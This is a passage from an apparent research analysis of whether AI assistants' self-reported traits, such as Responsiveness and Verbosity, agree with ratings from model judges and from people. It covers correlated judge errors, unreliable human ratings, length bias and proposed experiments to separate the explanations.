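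Alternatively, the score may partly measure a tendency to reject statements, the same problem that Meyer and colleagues found in one-sided questionnaires. A model gains points on all 29 Responsiveness items by disagreeing, even though some items are nearly opposites. For example, it gains points both for denying that it exactly follows instructions when it thinks another approach would be better and for denying "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification".

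Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest Responsiveness score and Gemma 3 27B the lowest. Capability could produce the link between self-report and model judges' scores without any shared standard, if more capable models both reject more statements and write answers that judges find more specific. Contreras found no significant difference in self-report between larger and smaller models, which counts against this explanation, but the groups were small and size is only a rough guide to capability.

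### Biases that judges share across developers

Other studies show that judges from different developers often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in the same 400 pairs and checked their choices against trusted labels. Each judge was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56 on average. The three judges were therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × .56)). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families does not by itself make judges' errors independent. Using judges from three developers, as Contreras did, may therefore be much less of a check than it seems.

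Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Among the leading models they tested, the correlation hardly changed when they adjusted for how difficult each pair was for weaker judges, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also further trained three small open models with reinforcement learning, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from .17 to .15. This is weak evidence against training as the cause, but adjusting small models is very different from training a commercial assistant.

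*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel to the Responsiveness result because it measured agreement among judges, among people and between the two. Five model judges and three people per item scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Scores for whether the language was acceptable correlated on average at .36 between two judges, .36 between two people and .21 between a judge and a person. If both groups had shared one common opinion, the last figure should also have been about .36. Judges agreed with people much more on whether an answer met the checkable requirements of its task, where their agreement with people was 88% of the agreement among people, compared with 58% for language.

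These figures are good evidence that judges can share a view that people don't hold. They are weaker evidence that judges share a standard of good assistance, because the judges may instead share a poor sense of what sounds natural in Odia or Marathi. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge erred in the same places. It lists several possible reasons, including overly literal reading, unwritten conventions, reluctance to give top marks and shared training, but its data could not distinguish between them.

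Some apparent shared bias may also come from unreliable human ratings. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other about the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning far better than three people did (Krippendorff's alpha of .41 versus .09). Each judge correlated with the human consensus at only .16 to .33, and the paper concludes that the judges were following a pattern shared by models. But if one person's ratings have a reliability of .09, the average of three people's ratings can hardly correlate above .48 with anything. The people's ratings were also usually within one point of each other, which left little variation for a judge's ratings to correlate with.

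Judges may differ more on simple factual checks. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, nearly the same three judges as Contreras, to check individual assertions. The judges differed consistently in strictness, and the paper reports kappas of .58 to .77 and describes them as not redundant. Judges that differ in strictness can still misread the same answer.

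*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. On Contreras's questionnaire, models gain Responsiveness points by denying that they state answers flatly. If their answers do express uncertainty, as this implies, judges with this bias would mark them down, which would weaken the link between self-reported Responsiveness and judges' ratings.

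### Verbosity and word count

Verbosity ratings can be compared with word counts. The models' average word counts correlated at .87 with the judges' average ratings and at .44 with people's. Contreras interprets this as a bias in the judges. He says their ratings are nearly reducible to length, while people give length only moderate weight.

Most of this gap could be noise. People's average ratings for Verbosity had a reliability of only .31, so even a perfect measure of the trait should correlate with them at no more than about .56. Correcting the correlation of .44 for this unreliability gives about .79, which is close to .87. The judges' reliance on length is also partly justified, because every model answered the same requests, and a longer answer to the same request often gives more than the user asked for.

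Length is a worse guide to verbosity when answers differ in how much of their text is useful. A 150-word answer that explained to the café user why the contract mattered and how to raise it with her friend might contain nothing superfluous. A judge that followed word count would still rate it as more verbose than the original 81-word answer, which included a disclaimer.

Self-reported Verbosity correlates at .40 with people's ratings and at only .12 with word count. It has no clear link with the judges' ratings. So if self-report and the judges share a standard, it doesn't apply to every trait.

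### Checking one model measure against another

Suppose a team wants to choose the most responsive of four assistants without paying for human ratings. The team gives the assistants a questionnaire and has model judges rate their answers. The table also shows the ratings people would have given, which the team never collects.

| Assistant | Self-report | Judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
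| B | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| C | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| D | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Self-report and the model judges rank the assistants in the same order, with A first, so the team concludes that the questionnaire works and chooses A. People would have chosen B and ranked A third. Adding another judge probably wouldn't reveal the mistake if it shared the others' preference for A's style. The judges are still somewhat useful, since they rank B, C and D in the same order as people do.

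If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the correlations in Contreras's study suggest that of 100 models in the upper half on self-reported Responsiveness, judges would place about 68 in the upper half too, but people only about 56. A team that had checked the questionnaire only against judges would expect people to place close to 68 there. W. W. Norton's rule of five more for each .10 of correlation would give higher figures, because it treats every score as simply high or low.

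### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Testing more models would help show whether the difference between people and judges is due to chance, but there are few independent developers, and the 25 models already come from 17 of them. More human ratings per model would also help. If the pattern is real, removing the noise from people's averages would widen the shortfall from .14 to about .19 and make it easier to detect.

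Researchers could test for a tendency to reject statements by rewriting the questionnaire so that half the Responsiveness items are scored by agreement. If the correlation with judges then disappeared, it would have come from how models answer questionnaires. If it remained, a shared standard would become more plausible.

Contreras also proposes paraphrasing the answers into a uniform style and having people and model judges rate both versions. If the judges had been responding to an attentive manner, their scores for the paraphrased versions should be closer to people's and less related to self-report. If they had noticed something in the content that people missed, their scores should hardly change. Researchers could also compare ordinary judges with models that have had no training as assistants, although these may follow instructions too poorly to be useful.

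These experiments would explain the disagreement but would not show whether the human raters or the model judges are right. Contreras's human raters were often inconsistent about Responsiveness, and the judges may have been better at recognising a specific answer. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) shows why an outside standard is useful. It compared judges' predictions of A/B tests with the real results and found that two judges agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the results.

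For Responsiveness, researchers could create such a standard by changing an important detail of a request. In one version, the café user might mention that her friend has already bankrupted two businesses. An assistant that responds to her situation should then give noticeably different advice, while a generic one might only mention the bankruptcies and give the same advice as before. If the judges' ratings predicted which assistants changed their advice appropriately, and people's ratings did not, the link between self-report and judges would be evidence that the questionnaire measures Responsiveness.
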